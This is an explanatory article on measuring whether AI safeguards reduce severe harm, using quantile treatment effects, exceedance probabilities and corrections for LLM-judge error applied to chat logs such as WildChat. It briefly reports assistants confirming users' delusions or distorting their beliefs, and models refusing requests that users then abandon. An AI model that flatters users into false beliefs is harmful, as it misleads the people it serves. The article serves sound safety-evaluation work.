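# Estimating whether an AI safeguard reduces severe harm or only average harm: quantile treatment effects from usage logs

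## Average harm, severe harm and what a usage log can show

A quantile treatment effect is the change that an intervention makes at a chosen point in the distribution of an outcome, such as the level that only the worst 1% of cases exceed. Statisticians and econometricians have used it since the 1970s, mostly where an average hides the part of the distribution that matters. In AI safety, for example, a chatbot filter may lower average harm by catching many mildly harmful conversations without preventing the few that end in serious harm. It is hard to tell from usage logs alone whether a filter reduced severe harm or only average harm when the company did not assign the filter at random.

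A safeguard, in the broad sense, is any measure meant to reduce harm from a deployed AI system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term more narrowly, as technical interventions that developers use to try to keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. One common kind is a classifier, a separate model that reads messages and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Others are a refusal policy, which developers train into the model itself so that it declines certain requests, and a routing rule, which sends risky conversations to a more cautious model.

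To compare outcomes, an analyst needs a harm score, a number for how harmful each conversation was. Usually a language model acting as an automated judge reads the transcript and assigns the score. The harm tail is the small share of conversations with the highest scores. The argument for studying the tail separately comes from other fields. In *Causal Inference for Quantile Treatment Effects*, Sun, Moodie and Nešlehová (2021) discuss floods, wildfires and pollution. They argue that an intervention that shifts the tail may also shift the mean, but that the shift in the tail can matter more for improbable events with a large impact.

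### A worked example

Suppose that a platform has 100,000 conversations and, for now, that an observer could see how each one would go with and without a safeguard.

| | Nobody has the safeguard | Everyone has the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations scoring 0 | 95,000 | 98,000 |
| Conversations scoring 10 | 4,900 | 1,900 |
| Conversations scoring 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean score | 0.58 | 0.28 |
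| 0.97 quantile | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 quantile | 10 | 10 |
| Share scoring 90 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the safeguard, the scores add up to 58,000 points (4,900 × 10 plus 100 × 90), or 0.58 per conversation. With it, they add up to 28,000, or 0.28 per conversation. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean score if everyone had the safeguard minus the mean score if nobody had it, here −0.30. Average harm has fallen by about half, but the ATE doesn't show that the 100 worst conversations all remain and that their share of the total harm has doubled, from 16% to 32%.

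The mean can also understate a reduction in severe harm. A different safeguard that brought all hundred severe conversations down to 0, and changed nothing else, would lower the mean only from 0.58 to 0.49. Its ATE would be less than a third the size of the ATE for the safeguard in the table.

*Tail-Calibrated Estimation of Extreme Quantile Treatment Effects* (Li and Castro-Camilo, 2026) defines the τ quantile as the smallest value y for which the share of outcomes at or below y is at least τ. The exact definition matters because harm scores often tie. Without the safeguard, 95% of conversations score 0 and the 0.97 quantile is 10. With it, 98% score 0, so the 0.97 quantile is 0. The quantile treatment effect (QTE) at τ is the τ quantile if everyone had the safeguard minus the τ quantile if nobody had it. The QTE is −10 at 0.97 and zero at both 0.99 and 0.9995. The 0.9995 quantile falls among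 the severe conversations and is 90 in both columns.

A high quantile can still miss the severe cases. In this example they begin beyond the 0.999 quantile, so an analyst who stopped at 0.97 would report a large improvement in "the tail" from a safeguard that prevented no severe harm. The exceedance probability, the share of outcomes above a fixed threshold, is clearer here because 0.1% of conversations score above 50 with or without the safeguard.

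### Two outcomes, of which the log holds one

The table compares the same conversations with the safeguard on and off. Each conversation has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the harm score if the safeguard is on, and Y(0), the score if it is off. For example, a user might ask for a phishing email. If the model would write one with the safeguard off and decline with it on, Y(0) is 10 and Y(1) is 0. The conversation happens under only one condition, so the other score can never be observed.

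Since nobody sees both scores for the same conversation, the ATE and the QTE compare populations rather than individual cases. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates the difference with twenty Greek gods and heart transplants. Ten would die if all had the operation and ten would die if none had it, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six gods and save six others. Similarly, the hundred severe conversations in the right-hand column of the harm table could be different from the hundred in the left. A safeguard might stop forty of them and provoke forty others, say by driving blocked users to more elaborate attempts, and no QTE would reveal it. That is often acceptable for a decision about the platform as a whole, because the amount of severe harm is the same.

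The notation also assumes that one conversation's outcome does not depend on whether another conversation had the safeguard. This assumption can fail on chat platforms, because a user who is refused can paste the same request into a new conversation. The safeguard in the first conversation then affects the outcome of the second.

### What a usage log records

A usage log is a system's record of its conversations. A well-known public example comes from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let it collect their chats. According to *WildChat* (2024), the project stored transcripts, IP addresses and request headers, which show the user's browser version and accepted languages. The published data include a hashed (scrambled) form of each IP address and the user's country and state.

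Logs differ considerably in what else they record. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of refusals in public chat logs, lists the fields of two large collections. Each WildChat entry includes a time stamp, the exact model version and the sampling settings, which control how random a reply is. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations from a public demonstration site, has none of these and no user identifier. An analyst can therefore use WildChat, but not LMSYS-Chat-1M, to check whether harm varied over the months or whether a few persistent users caused most of it.

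Even a detailed log identifies people imperfectly, because several people may share one IP address and one person may use several. To exclude shared networks, the longitudinal study *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 hashed addresses from WildChat's largest release. This removed 677,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of those then in the data. If severe harm is concentrated among a few heavy users, a filter like this could change the tail of the harm distribution far more than the mean.

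The text also does not show what happened to anyone after the chat ended, so a harm score rates the conversation and can only stand in for its consequences. The public version of WildChat's largest release also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times. This gap matters especially for studying severe harm, because on the invented platform such a filter could delete most of the hundred conversations that score 90 and very few of the 95,000 that score 0. Researchers can apply for access to a fuller version, which Kireyev used, and an operator with its own complete logs does not have this problem.

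### Why operators often cannot randomise

The cleanest way to learn what a safeguard does is to assign it to conversations at random. *Causal Inference* explains why with a thought experiment. If a coin toss splits a population into two groups and the research assistants treat the wrong group by mistake, the study's result stays the same, because either group would have shown the same risk under the same treatment. The book calls such groups exchangeable. Software companies routinely run randomized trials, which they call A/B tests.

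Kireyev describes several obstacles to studying refusals with randomised experiments. To test a refusal policy, an operator must deliberately comply with risky requests that the policy would have refused, because those requests make the test informative. Many companies build products on another firm's model and reach it only through a fixed interface, so they have no setting that makes the model refuse more or less. They could switch providers, but that would also change the model's ability, style, speed and price. Finally, nobody can run an experiment on past behaviour, such as what GPT-4 refused in 2023.

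The ethical obstacle is greatest when a test removes protection that users already have. An operator introducing a new classifier can switch it on for a random half of its users without leaving the other half worse off than before, though withholding it becomes harder to justify once early results suggest that it works. A company without access to the model's settings can still randomise its own filter in front of the model. Kireyev prefers an A/B test, where one is available, for measuring effects on a whole population. Logs are most useful when the safeguard already applies to every user, when another organisation controls it, or when the question is about a past period.

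### What a fair comparison requires

Without randomisation, the conversations that had the safeguard may differ from the others in ways that also affect harm. A confounder is a variable that affects both which conversations get the safeguard and how harmful the outcome is.

Suppose all hundred severe conversations on the invented platform come from accounts the operator has warned before, which produce 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations. The operator runs the safeguard on a random 80% of the conversations from warned accounts and a random 20% of the rest. The log then contains 26,000 conversations with the safeguard, 80 of them severe, and 74,000 without it, 20 of them severe. Comparing these rates directly, 0.31% and 0.03%, makes the safeguard appear to have made severe harm eleven times as common. A comparison within the warned accounts shows that it has no effect on severe harm, since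 the severe rate is 1% both with the safeguard (80 of 8,000 conversations) and without it (20 of 2,000).

The pattern is well known in medicine. In a hypothetical case from *Causal Inference*, aspirin halves the risk of death, yet people on aspirin die one and a half times as often as people who do not take it, because doctors prescribe it to patients already at risk of heart problems. The pattern also appears in chat logs. Users of Koala-13b, an open chat model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but Kireyev found that the gap shrank to 3 points after adjusting for what the users had asked.

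The propensity score is the probability that a conversation gets the safeguard, given its covariates (the characteristics the analyst has measured). On the invented platform, it is 0.8 for a conversation from a warned account and 0.2 for any other. Sun and colleagues describe the score's balancing property, which is that among cases with the same true propensity score, the covariates have the same distribution with and without the treatment. An analyst with fifty covariates can therefore adjust for the score instead of adjusting for each covariate.

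All of this works only if the log contains the confounders. The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that, among conversations with the same covariates, getting the safeguard is independent of the two potential outcomes. On the platform, this is true as long as the log records which accounts had warnings. If the warnings are in a separate database that the analyst never sees, the assumption fails and the elevenfold error returns, and the analyst can't detect it from the log. *Quantile regression outcome-adaptive lasso* (2023), a paper on choosing covariates for quantile effects, describes the assumption as vital to a causal reading of the QTE but untestable. The usual advice is to make the assumption more plausible by considering as many pre-treatment covariates as possible.

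A fair comparison also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of conversation must have had some chance of running with the safeguard and some chance of running without it. Suppose the operator had applied the safeguard to every conversation from a warned account. All hundred severe conversations would then have happened with the safeguard on, and no adjustment could make up for the lack of conversations from warned accounts without it. Real safeguards come close to this. Llama-2-13b-chat, the most heavily guarded case in Kireyev's data, refused 68% of risky requests, and for nearly half of them the estimated probability of refusal was above 0.9. Operators have good reason to be strictest where they fear the worst outcomes, so overlap is likely to be thinnest in the part of the log needed to estimate the effect on severe harm.

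### Two open questions

The change in the tail is hard to estimate because few conversations fall there. A mean uses all 100,000 conversations, but only about 100 lie above the 0.999 quantile, and a real log splits those between conversations with the safeguard and those without. Li and Castro-Camilo point out that near the extremes a small disturbance in the data can change the estimated quantile a lot. They also note that methods for removing confounding and the statistical theory of extreme values have developed largely separately. They apply their method to heavy rain in the Austrian Alps, and Sun and colleagues apply theirs to copper in the Bavarian Danube. Kireyev uses AI logs but estimates an average effect, on whether users write another message.

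Covariates that suffice for comparing mean harm may not suffice for comparing the tail. *Causal Inference* explains that a fair comparison of means requires only that the two groups would have had the same mean under the same treatment. Groups can meet that condition while the rest of their distributions differ. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 conversations. With no safeguard, the first would have 58 conversations scoring 10 and none scoring 90, and the second would have 22 scoring 10 and 4 scoring 90, with all other conversations scoring 0. Both means are 0.58. If only the first group gets a safeguard, and that safeguard does nothing, a comparison of means correctly shows no effect, but a comparison of severe cases makes the safeguard appear to have prevented four. An analyst who chose covariates because they predict mean harm might see no need to adjust for whatever distinguishes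 these two groups.

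## Choosing the harm score, the unit and the measure of the tail

Before estimating a safeguard's effect, an analyst has to choose which unit to count, how to score its harm and which number will represent the tail. Analysts who choose differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same log.

### Messages, conversations or users

Each row of the data can be a message, a conversation, or a user over a fixed period such as a week. This choice strongly affects the rate of severe cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The rate per user is higher, and grows with the length of the period, because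 a user sends many messages and counts if any of them qualifies. At the estimated rates for psychosis and mania, the worst 0.05% of users would all show such signs, but most of the worst 0.05% of messages would not.

The unit also affects which improvements are visible. Suppose that ten users of a platform each have ten severe conversations in a month, and a safeguard reduces this to five each. The total falls from 100 to 50. If the analyst scores each user by their worst conversation, the scores don't change, because every user still has severe conversations. Scoring users by their number of severe conversations would show the improvement.

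Platforms that publish content face a similar choice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of all views that go to policy-violating content, so each violating item counts in proportion to its views. The paper also mentions a complementary measure, "user reach", which is the share of daily users who saw at least one such item.

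Single messages are often too small a unit for severe harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something different after earlier signs of distress. Some risks emerge only across separate conversations, and for these OpenAI gave ChatGPT short notes about earlier safety-relevant context. A judge that scores one message at a time would miss such cases, and scoring one conversation at a time would still miss the risks that span several.

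Another reason to prefer users is that a safeguard can change the number of messages or conversations, and with it the denominator. If blocked users open 25,000 extra harmless conversations on a platform that had 100,000, the severe share falls from 0.1% to 0.08% even though the same hundred severe conversations took place. A list of users drawn up before the safeguard starts does not grow in this way. Grouping by user also keeps a refused request and the user's second attempt in the same row. However, it leaves fewer rows and gives the judge more text to read in each. Some logs, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M, have no user identifier, so the conversation is the largest unit available.

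### How a severity scale works in practice

The most detailed public example of severity scoring on a large AI log is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They searched about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, for what they call disempowerment. This is when a conversation leads a user to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

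For each of these three kinds of harm, Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe. To save computation, a smaller model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%, for Opus 4.5 to rate. In a check on 5,000 other conversations, the smaller model discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on any of the three harms.

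The screening step also removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the scores cover harm to the user but not harm the user wanted to do to someone else. They could help evaluate a safeguard against flattering users' delusions, but evaluating a filter for weapons requests would require a different scale.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

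These ratings describe potential harm, meaning that the conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. Transcripts rarely show whether it did. Sharma and colleagues counted actual harm only where the text contained a sign of it, such as a user regretting having sent a message the assistant wrote. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of actions in 0.018%, and of moral judgements in none. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. They also looked for signs of actual harm in conversations with moderate potential for it, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%.

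A score for actual harm is closer to what an operator cares about, but it can be misleading because it depends on users writing back. Kireyev's study of refusals found that users were somewhat less likely to write again after a refusal. A safeguard that makes people leave earlier could therefore lower the measured rate of actual harm without preventing any. A score for potential harm is less affected by this problem, so it is usually the better main outcome, with actual harm as a secondary one.

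User ratings are a poor measure of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those with actual distortion of beliefs. A harm score based on dissatisfaction would therefore rank some of the most harmful conversations among the least harmful.

### Quantiles, exceedance probabilities and worst-case means

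Quantiles work poorly on scores like these because the scores have only a few levels and almost every conversation gets the lowest one. At a rate of 76 severe cases per 100,000, only quantiles above 0.99924 reach the severe cases, so a QTE at 0.99 or even 0.999 misses them.

Labour economists have met a milder form of this problem. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) analyses a job training programme in which 30% of the outcomes were zero, and many of the estimated effects at low quantiles were exactly zero. In a chat log, 95% or more of the outcomes can be zero.

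Above 0.99924 there is a different difficulty. As *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) points out, ties turn the quantile function into a step function. The QTE is then either zero or a jump from one level to another. Two other measures of the tail avoid this:

- The difference in exceedance probability is P(Y(1) > c) − P(Y(0) > c), where c is the severity threshold.
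- The worst-case mean is the average score among the worst 1 − τ of cases. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) gives its usual names, expected shortfall and conditional value-at-risk, and notes that it has replaced the quantile as the official risk measure for banks' minimum capital. If q(α) is the α quantile, the worst-case mean is the integral of q(α) from τ to 1, divided by 1 − τ. In a log, the analyst sorts the scores and averages the top ones, so ties cause no difficulty.

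Suppose 95,000 conversations score 0, 4,924 score 10 and 76 score 90, and a safeguard lowers some of the severe conversations from 90 to 10. The table compares the measures for safeguards of different strengths.

| Severe conversations left, of 76 | Change in share above 50 | QTE at 0.99 | QTE at 0.9995 | Change in mean of worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | −0.025 points | 0 | 0 | −20.0 |
| 50 | −0.026 points | 0 | −80 | −20.8 |
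| 38 | −0.038 points | 0 | −80 | −30.4 |
| 0 | −0.076 points | 0 | −80 | −60.8 |

At the 0.9995 quantile, one fewer severe conversation is enough to change the QTE from zero to −80. Once it has dropped, the QTE stays the same whether the safeguard leaves fifty severe conversations or none. The other two measures change gradually with the number of severe conversations.

The worst-case mean depends on the scores assigned to the harm levels, and a scale from none to severe doesn't establish that a severe case is nine times as bad as a mild one. It also depends on how large a share of conversations counts as "worst". In this example, 924 of the 1,000 conversations in the worst 1% are mild cases, which score only 10. Halving the severe cases lowers the group's mean from 16.1 to 13.0, but removing every mild case and no severe one would lower it to 6.8, so a safeguard that does nothing about severe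 harm would look better. The share counted as worst should therefore be no larger than the share of conversations that are severe without the safeguard.

An exceedance probability needs only a threshold, which can be the line between two labels. But it doesn't reflect changes that don't cross the threshold. If a safeguard turned catastrophic outcomes into severe ones, and both were above the threshold, the share above it would stay the same. Reporting results for two or three thresholds reduces this problem.

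A change in a share can be much simpler to estimate than a change in frequency. In the analysis of doctor visits in *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016), the treatment reduced the share of people who saw no doctor from 43% to 37%. Its effect on how often people went was harder to determine, partly because nobody's visits can be observed both with and without the treatment.

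When a score has only a few labels and is mostly zeros, the exceedance probability is the better main result, at a threshold the analyst fixes before seeing any outcomes. A QTE is useful when the score is finely graded in meaningful units, such as money lost to a scam, and no threshold stands out. The worst-case mean suits the same kind of score when the size of the worst outcomes matters, because a quantile stays the same however bad the outcomes beyond it become.

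### When the judge makes mistakes

The examples so far assume that the judge is always right. When severe cases are rare, even a very accurate judge produces many false alarms. Two rates describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly severe cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag.

Suppose that 76 of 100,000 conversations are severe, and that the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. On average, it correctly flags 68.4 conversations (0.9 × 76) and wrongly flags 99.9 (0.001 × 99,924), so only 41% of the conversations it flags are severe. OpenAI compares its own detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

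Now suppose that a safeguard halves the number of severe conversations, from 76 to 38. The judge flags 34.2 of them and wrongly flags 100.0 others, for a total of 134.2. The measures of the tail respond very differently:

- The number of flagged conversations falls by 34 per 100,000, close to the true fall of 38. The false alarms are nearly the same with and without the safeguard, so they cancel.
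- The percentage reduction appears to be 20% instead of 50%, because the false alarms inflate the starting figure.
- The QTE at 0.9995 goes from −80 to zero. With the false alarms, more than 0.05% of conversations have a severe score in both conditions, and the jump moves to quantiles around 0.9985.

The cancellation works only if the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. The errors may differ because a safeguard changes the text that the judge reads. If refusals and warnings in the transcript cut the judge's false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the number of flagged conversations would fall from 168 to 118. The safeguard would then appear to reduce severe harm by 30%, although it had prevented none.

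#### Correcting the rate with human labels

The standard remedy is to have people label some of the same conversations, estimate the judge's error rates from them, and work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this because the uncorrected rate is generally biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

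true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example without the safeguard, this is (0.001683 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, which recovers the true rate of 0.00076.

The correction is sensitive to small errors when outcomes are rare because it subtracts one small number from another. Estimating the false alarm rate at 0.12% instead of 0.1% would lower the corrected figure from 76 severe conversations per 100,000 to 54. Estimating that rate precisely takes many labels. Among 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that are not severe, the judge would wrongly flag about ten, give or take three. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 35 per 100,000, nearly half the quantity being estimated. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the variance formula, and Pinterest chooses the size of its human validation sample mainly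 to measure false alarms.

They also warn against estimating the error rates on a convenient set of examples. A judge may classify risky content less accurately, so its error rates in the log can differ from those on a test set. Pinterest draws its human-labelled subsample from the same random sample that it uses for the estimate. Risky content is more likely to be included in that sample, which raised the share of violating items between six and eleven times in three policy areas, and is then given less weight. To study a safeguard, the analyst would need such a subsample both with and without the safeguard, to check whether the judge's errors differ.

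A method that takes less work is to have people review every conversation that the judge flags. In the example, they would review about 300 conversations from two logs of 100,000. If the reviewers are right, the false alarms disappear and the counts become 68 and 34. Both counts are about 10% too low because they leave out the cases the judge missed, but the 50% reduction is correct as long as the judge misses the same share in both conditions.

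No formula can correct for a judge that misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transaction agents that reported no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. When a judge reports no defects, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. An operator whose judge finds no severe cases has therefore learned very little unless people have also read a sample of the conversations the judge passed.

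Human labels contain errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an analyst who treats them as the truth measures the judge's agreement with the labellers, which may differ from its accuracy. The difference could be large for severe harm. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's responses in conversations about mental health agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

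In the Claude.ai study, Sharma and colleagues compared their judge with a human labeller on 350 ratings from 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. This is reasonable evidence that the judge can rank conversations, but establishing a false alarm rate of around one in a thousand would take thousands of labels. The judge reportedly flagged 0.076% of conversations as severe, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that share. But it is unclear how many of those roughly 1,140 conversations a careful human reader would also call severe, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

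### Whether a smaller tail means that nobody was harmed

Even with a perfect judge, none of these measures can show that a safeguard harmed nobody, because they compare populations rather than the same person's outcomes with and without the safeguard. A safeguard can shrink the tail while making some users worse off, for example by refusing to talk to people in a crisis who would have calmed down if the conversation had continued.

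*Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example in which the outcome distributions can't show whether an intervention harms anyone. Suppose people's well-being follows the same bell curve with and without the intervention, so every QTE is zero. If each person's two outcomes are identical, the intervention affects nobody, but if they are independent, the worst-affected tenth of people lose about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Even a randomised experiment would produce the same observable data in both cases.

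Some economists defend quantile effects by arguing that a policymaker should choose between whole distributions. Kallus replies that this treats the decision as a choice between two lotteries, and that anyone concerned with fairness should care what happens to particular people. The objection matters most when an operator wants to claim that the safeguard is harmless, or when the people it harms differ from the people it protects.

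Although the number of people harmed is unknowable, the data do limit it. Kallus, in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits for outcomes that are either good or bad. Let p₀(x) be the rate of severe harm without the safeguard among users with covariates x, and p₁(x) the rate with it. The share of users who suffer severe harm only because of the safeguard lies between these values, each averaged over all users:

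- at least the average of p₁(x) − p₀(x), counting groups where the rate falls as zero
- at most the average of the smaller of p₁(x) and 1 − p₀(x).

Suppose that severe harm falls from 76 to 38 users per 100,000. Without covariates, the lower limit on the number of users the safeguard harmed is zero and the upper limit is 38. The safeguard may have protected 38 users and harmed nobody, or protected all 76 and harmed 38 others. Now suppose that the log also shows which users had earlier warnings. Severe cases fall from 66 to 18 among the 10,000 users with warnings but rise from 10 to 20 among the other 90,000. The lower limit is now ten, so the safeguard must have harmed at least that many users even though it halved severe harm overall.

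For rare harms, covariates help only with the lower limit. The upper limit stays at the overall rate of severe harm with the safeguard, unless p₀(x) and p₁(x) add up to more than one for some very high-risk group. The upper limit is still useful to an operator, because the number of users newly harmed can't exceed the number of severe cases that remain. Both limits require the same fair comparison as any other effect estimated from a log, and are subject to its sampling error. A rise from 10 to 20 cases could easily be chance.

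Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people, which measured whether they found a job within six months. Moving everyone from private to public job counselling would have slightly increased the share who found work. The lower limit on the share harmed was zero without covariates, but with them the limit and its confidence interval were above zero, so the change would have kept some people from finding a job. The method cannot identify those people individually. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose estimated average effect is unfavourable, which in the example above would be the 90,000 users without earlier warnings.

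## Finding a fair comparison in the logs

In most logs, some conversations had the safeguard and others did not. The reason only some had it determines what an analyst can learn by comparing the two groups.

### Safeguards that respond to apparent risk

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a real-time router that sends sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to models meant to handle them better. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says the router decides message by message and can switch models mid-chat (quoted in Willison, 2025).

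Suppose that 100 of a platform's 100,000 conversations would end in severe harm without a router. The router picks out 1,000 conversations, including 80 of those 100, and prevents severe harm in 40 of the 80. The log then shows 40 severe cases among the 1,000 routed conversations (4%) and 20 among the other 99,000 (0.02%). Severe harm is about 200 times as common in the routed conversations, although the router prevented 40 severe cases and caused none.

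Conversation length also biases the comparison, because a longer conversation contains more messages that could set off the router and more opportunities for something to go wrong. An analyst can reduce this bias by starting each comparison at the first message that showed signs of distress and scoring only what follows.

If the router follows a fixed rule, there are no unrouted conversations with equally strong signs of distress to compare with the routed ones, so overlap fails. The analyst needs some other reason why the platform treated similar conversations differently, such as chance in the model's replies, a cut-off in a classifier's score, a gradual rollout, a setting that users choose, or a release date.

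### Chance in the model's replies

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request and later answer the identical one. To measure how often this happens, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls randomness). Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At a temperature of 1.0, the five labels disagreed for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At zero, where replies should be nearly identical, they still disagreed for 5% to 12%. Part of that disagreement came from inconsistent labelling, so the figures at 1.0 also overstate how often the four models changed their behaviour.

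When chance decides whether the model refuses, the refused and answered copies of a prompt form a natural experiment. But chance seems to matter least for the most serious requests. In Larsen's exploratory breakdown by topic, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 labels agreed. None of the self-harm prompts were unstable, although there were only 15 of them. Prompts containing obviously dangerous words also tended to get more consistent replies.

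A harmful answer can also be too rare to appear in a log. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 random replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. If a question has a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer and appears 100 times in a log, there is a 99% chance that the log contains no harmful answer to it. The analyst would then have no harmful answers to compare, even though the risk is real for a platform that handles billions of messages.

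This design suits refusals by the model itself but not a classifier that reads the model's reply. Suppose a prompt usually produces a harmless reply and occasionally a dangerous one, which the classifier blocks. The blocked and unblocked conversations start with the same prompt, but the blocked ones had worse replies and would have been more harmful without the classifier. Random variation in the replies is then a confounder, because it affects both the blocking and the harm. A classifier that reads only the prompt avoids this problem, but it normally treats identical prompts the same way, which leaves no blocked and unblocked conversations with the same prompt to compare.

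### Kireyev's study of refused and answered prompts

Kireyev used chance refusals to measure whether users stop writing after a model refuses them. The study covers 354,127 conversations with 15 models, taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appear in more than one sample, so Kireyev analysed 19 combinations of model and sample separately. WildChat used a temperature of 1.0 almost throughout, so chance always affected the models' responses and the level of randomness was nearly constant.

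For each conversation, a judge model recorded whether the first reply was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message. To compare similar prompts, Kireyev described each one by a moderation score, which rates how risky the text is, and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The analysis keeps only prompts with a moderation score above 0.01, since refusals are concentrated there. One of these prompts, a request for a story based on the film *Encanto*, appears ten times in the data for a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and wrote the story once.

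The study estimates the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that the model actually refused. This differs from the ATE, which would average over all the risky prompts, including those the model almost never refuses. Kireyev estimated it in four ways:

- Score matching pairs each refused prompt with an answered prompt that has a similar moderation score. This can produce odd pairs, such as a request for code to destroy the world and an exam question about the facial nerve.
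- Embedding matching also requires the two prompts to have similar content.
- Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), the main method, uses every conversation.
- Trimmed AIPW leaves out prompts whose estimated probability of refusal is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

AIPW starts with a prediction, m(X), of the chance that a user who sent prompt X would write again after an answer. With Y equal to 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not, e(X) the estimated probability of refusal, and R the number of refused conversations, the estimate is:

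effect = (1/R) × [sum over refused of (Y − m(X)) − sum over answered of e(X)/(1 − e(X)) × (Y − m(X))]

The first sum compares what refused users did with what the model predicts they would have done after an answer. The second corrects that prediction where it was wrong for users who did get an answer, and gives most weight to prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the predicted chance of another message was 29%. The user left, so the conversation adds −0.29 to the total. In the answered one, the prediction was 37% and the refusal probability was about a half. That user left too, which suggests that the prediction was too high, and the conversation adds +0.37. (The predictions differ because Kireyev trained them on different parts of the data.)

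Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who wrote again, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The table gives these seven and three others that show where the method works poorly.

| Model and sample | Refused conversations | Effect on writing again (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
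| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky prompts) | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky prompts) | 5,943 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | 600 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky prompts) | 2,311 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general traffic) | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | 537 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
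| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky prompts) | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky prompts) | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat (LMSYS), not precise enough | 1,608 | −24.5 | −36.1 to −12.9 |

Adjustment removed most of Koala-13b's raw gap of 21 points, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue the conversation, whatever the model replies. It made much less difference for the GPT-4 versions. An analyst therefore can't assume that a raw gap is badly wrong, or guess the size of the error.

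Both GPT-4o results come from the same model version on the same website, but the estimated effect is more than twice as large in general traffic as in the sample deliberately chosen to be risky. An effect measured on one group of users may therefore not apply to another. This matters for severe harm because the users most at risk may be a small and unusual group.

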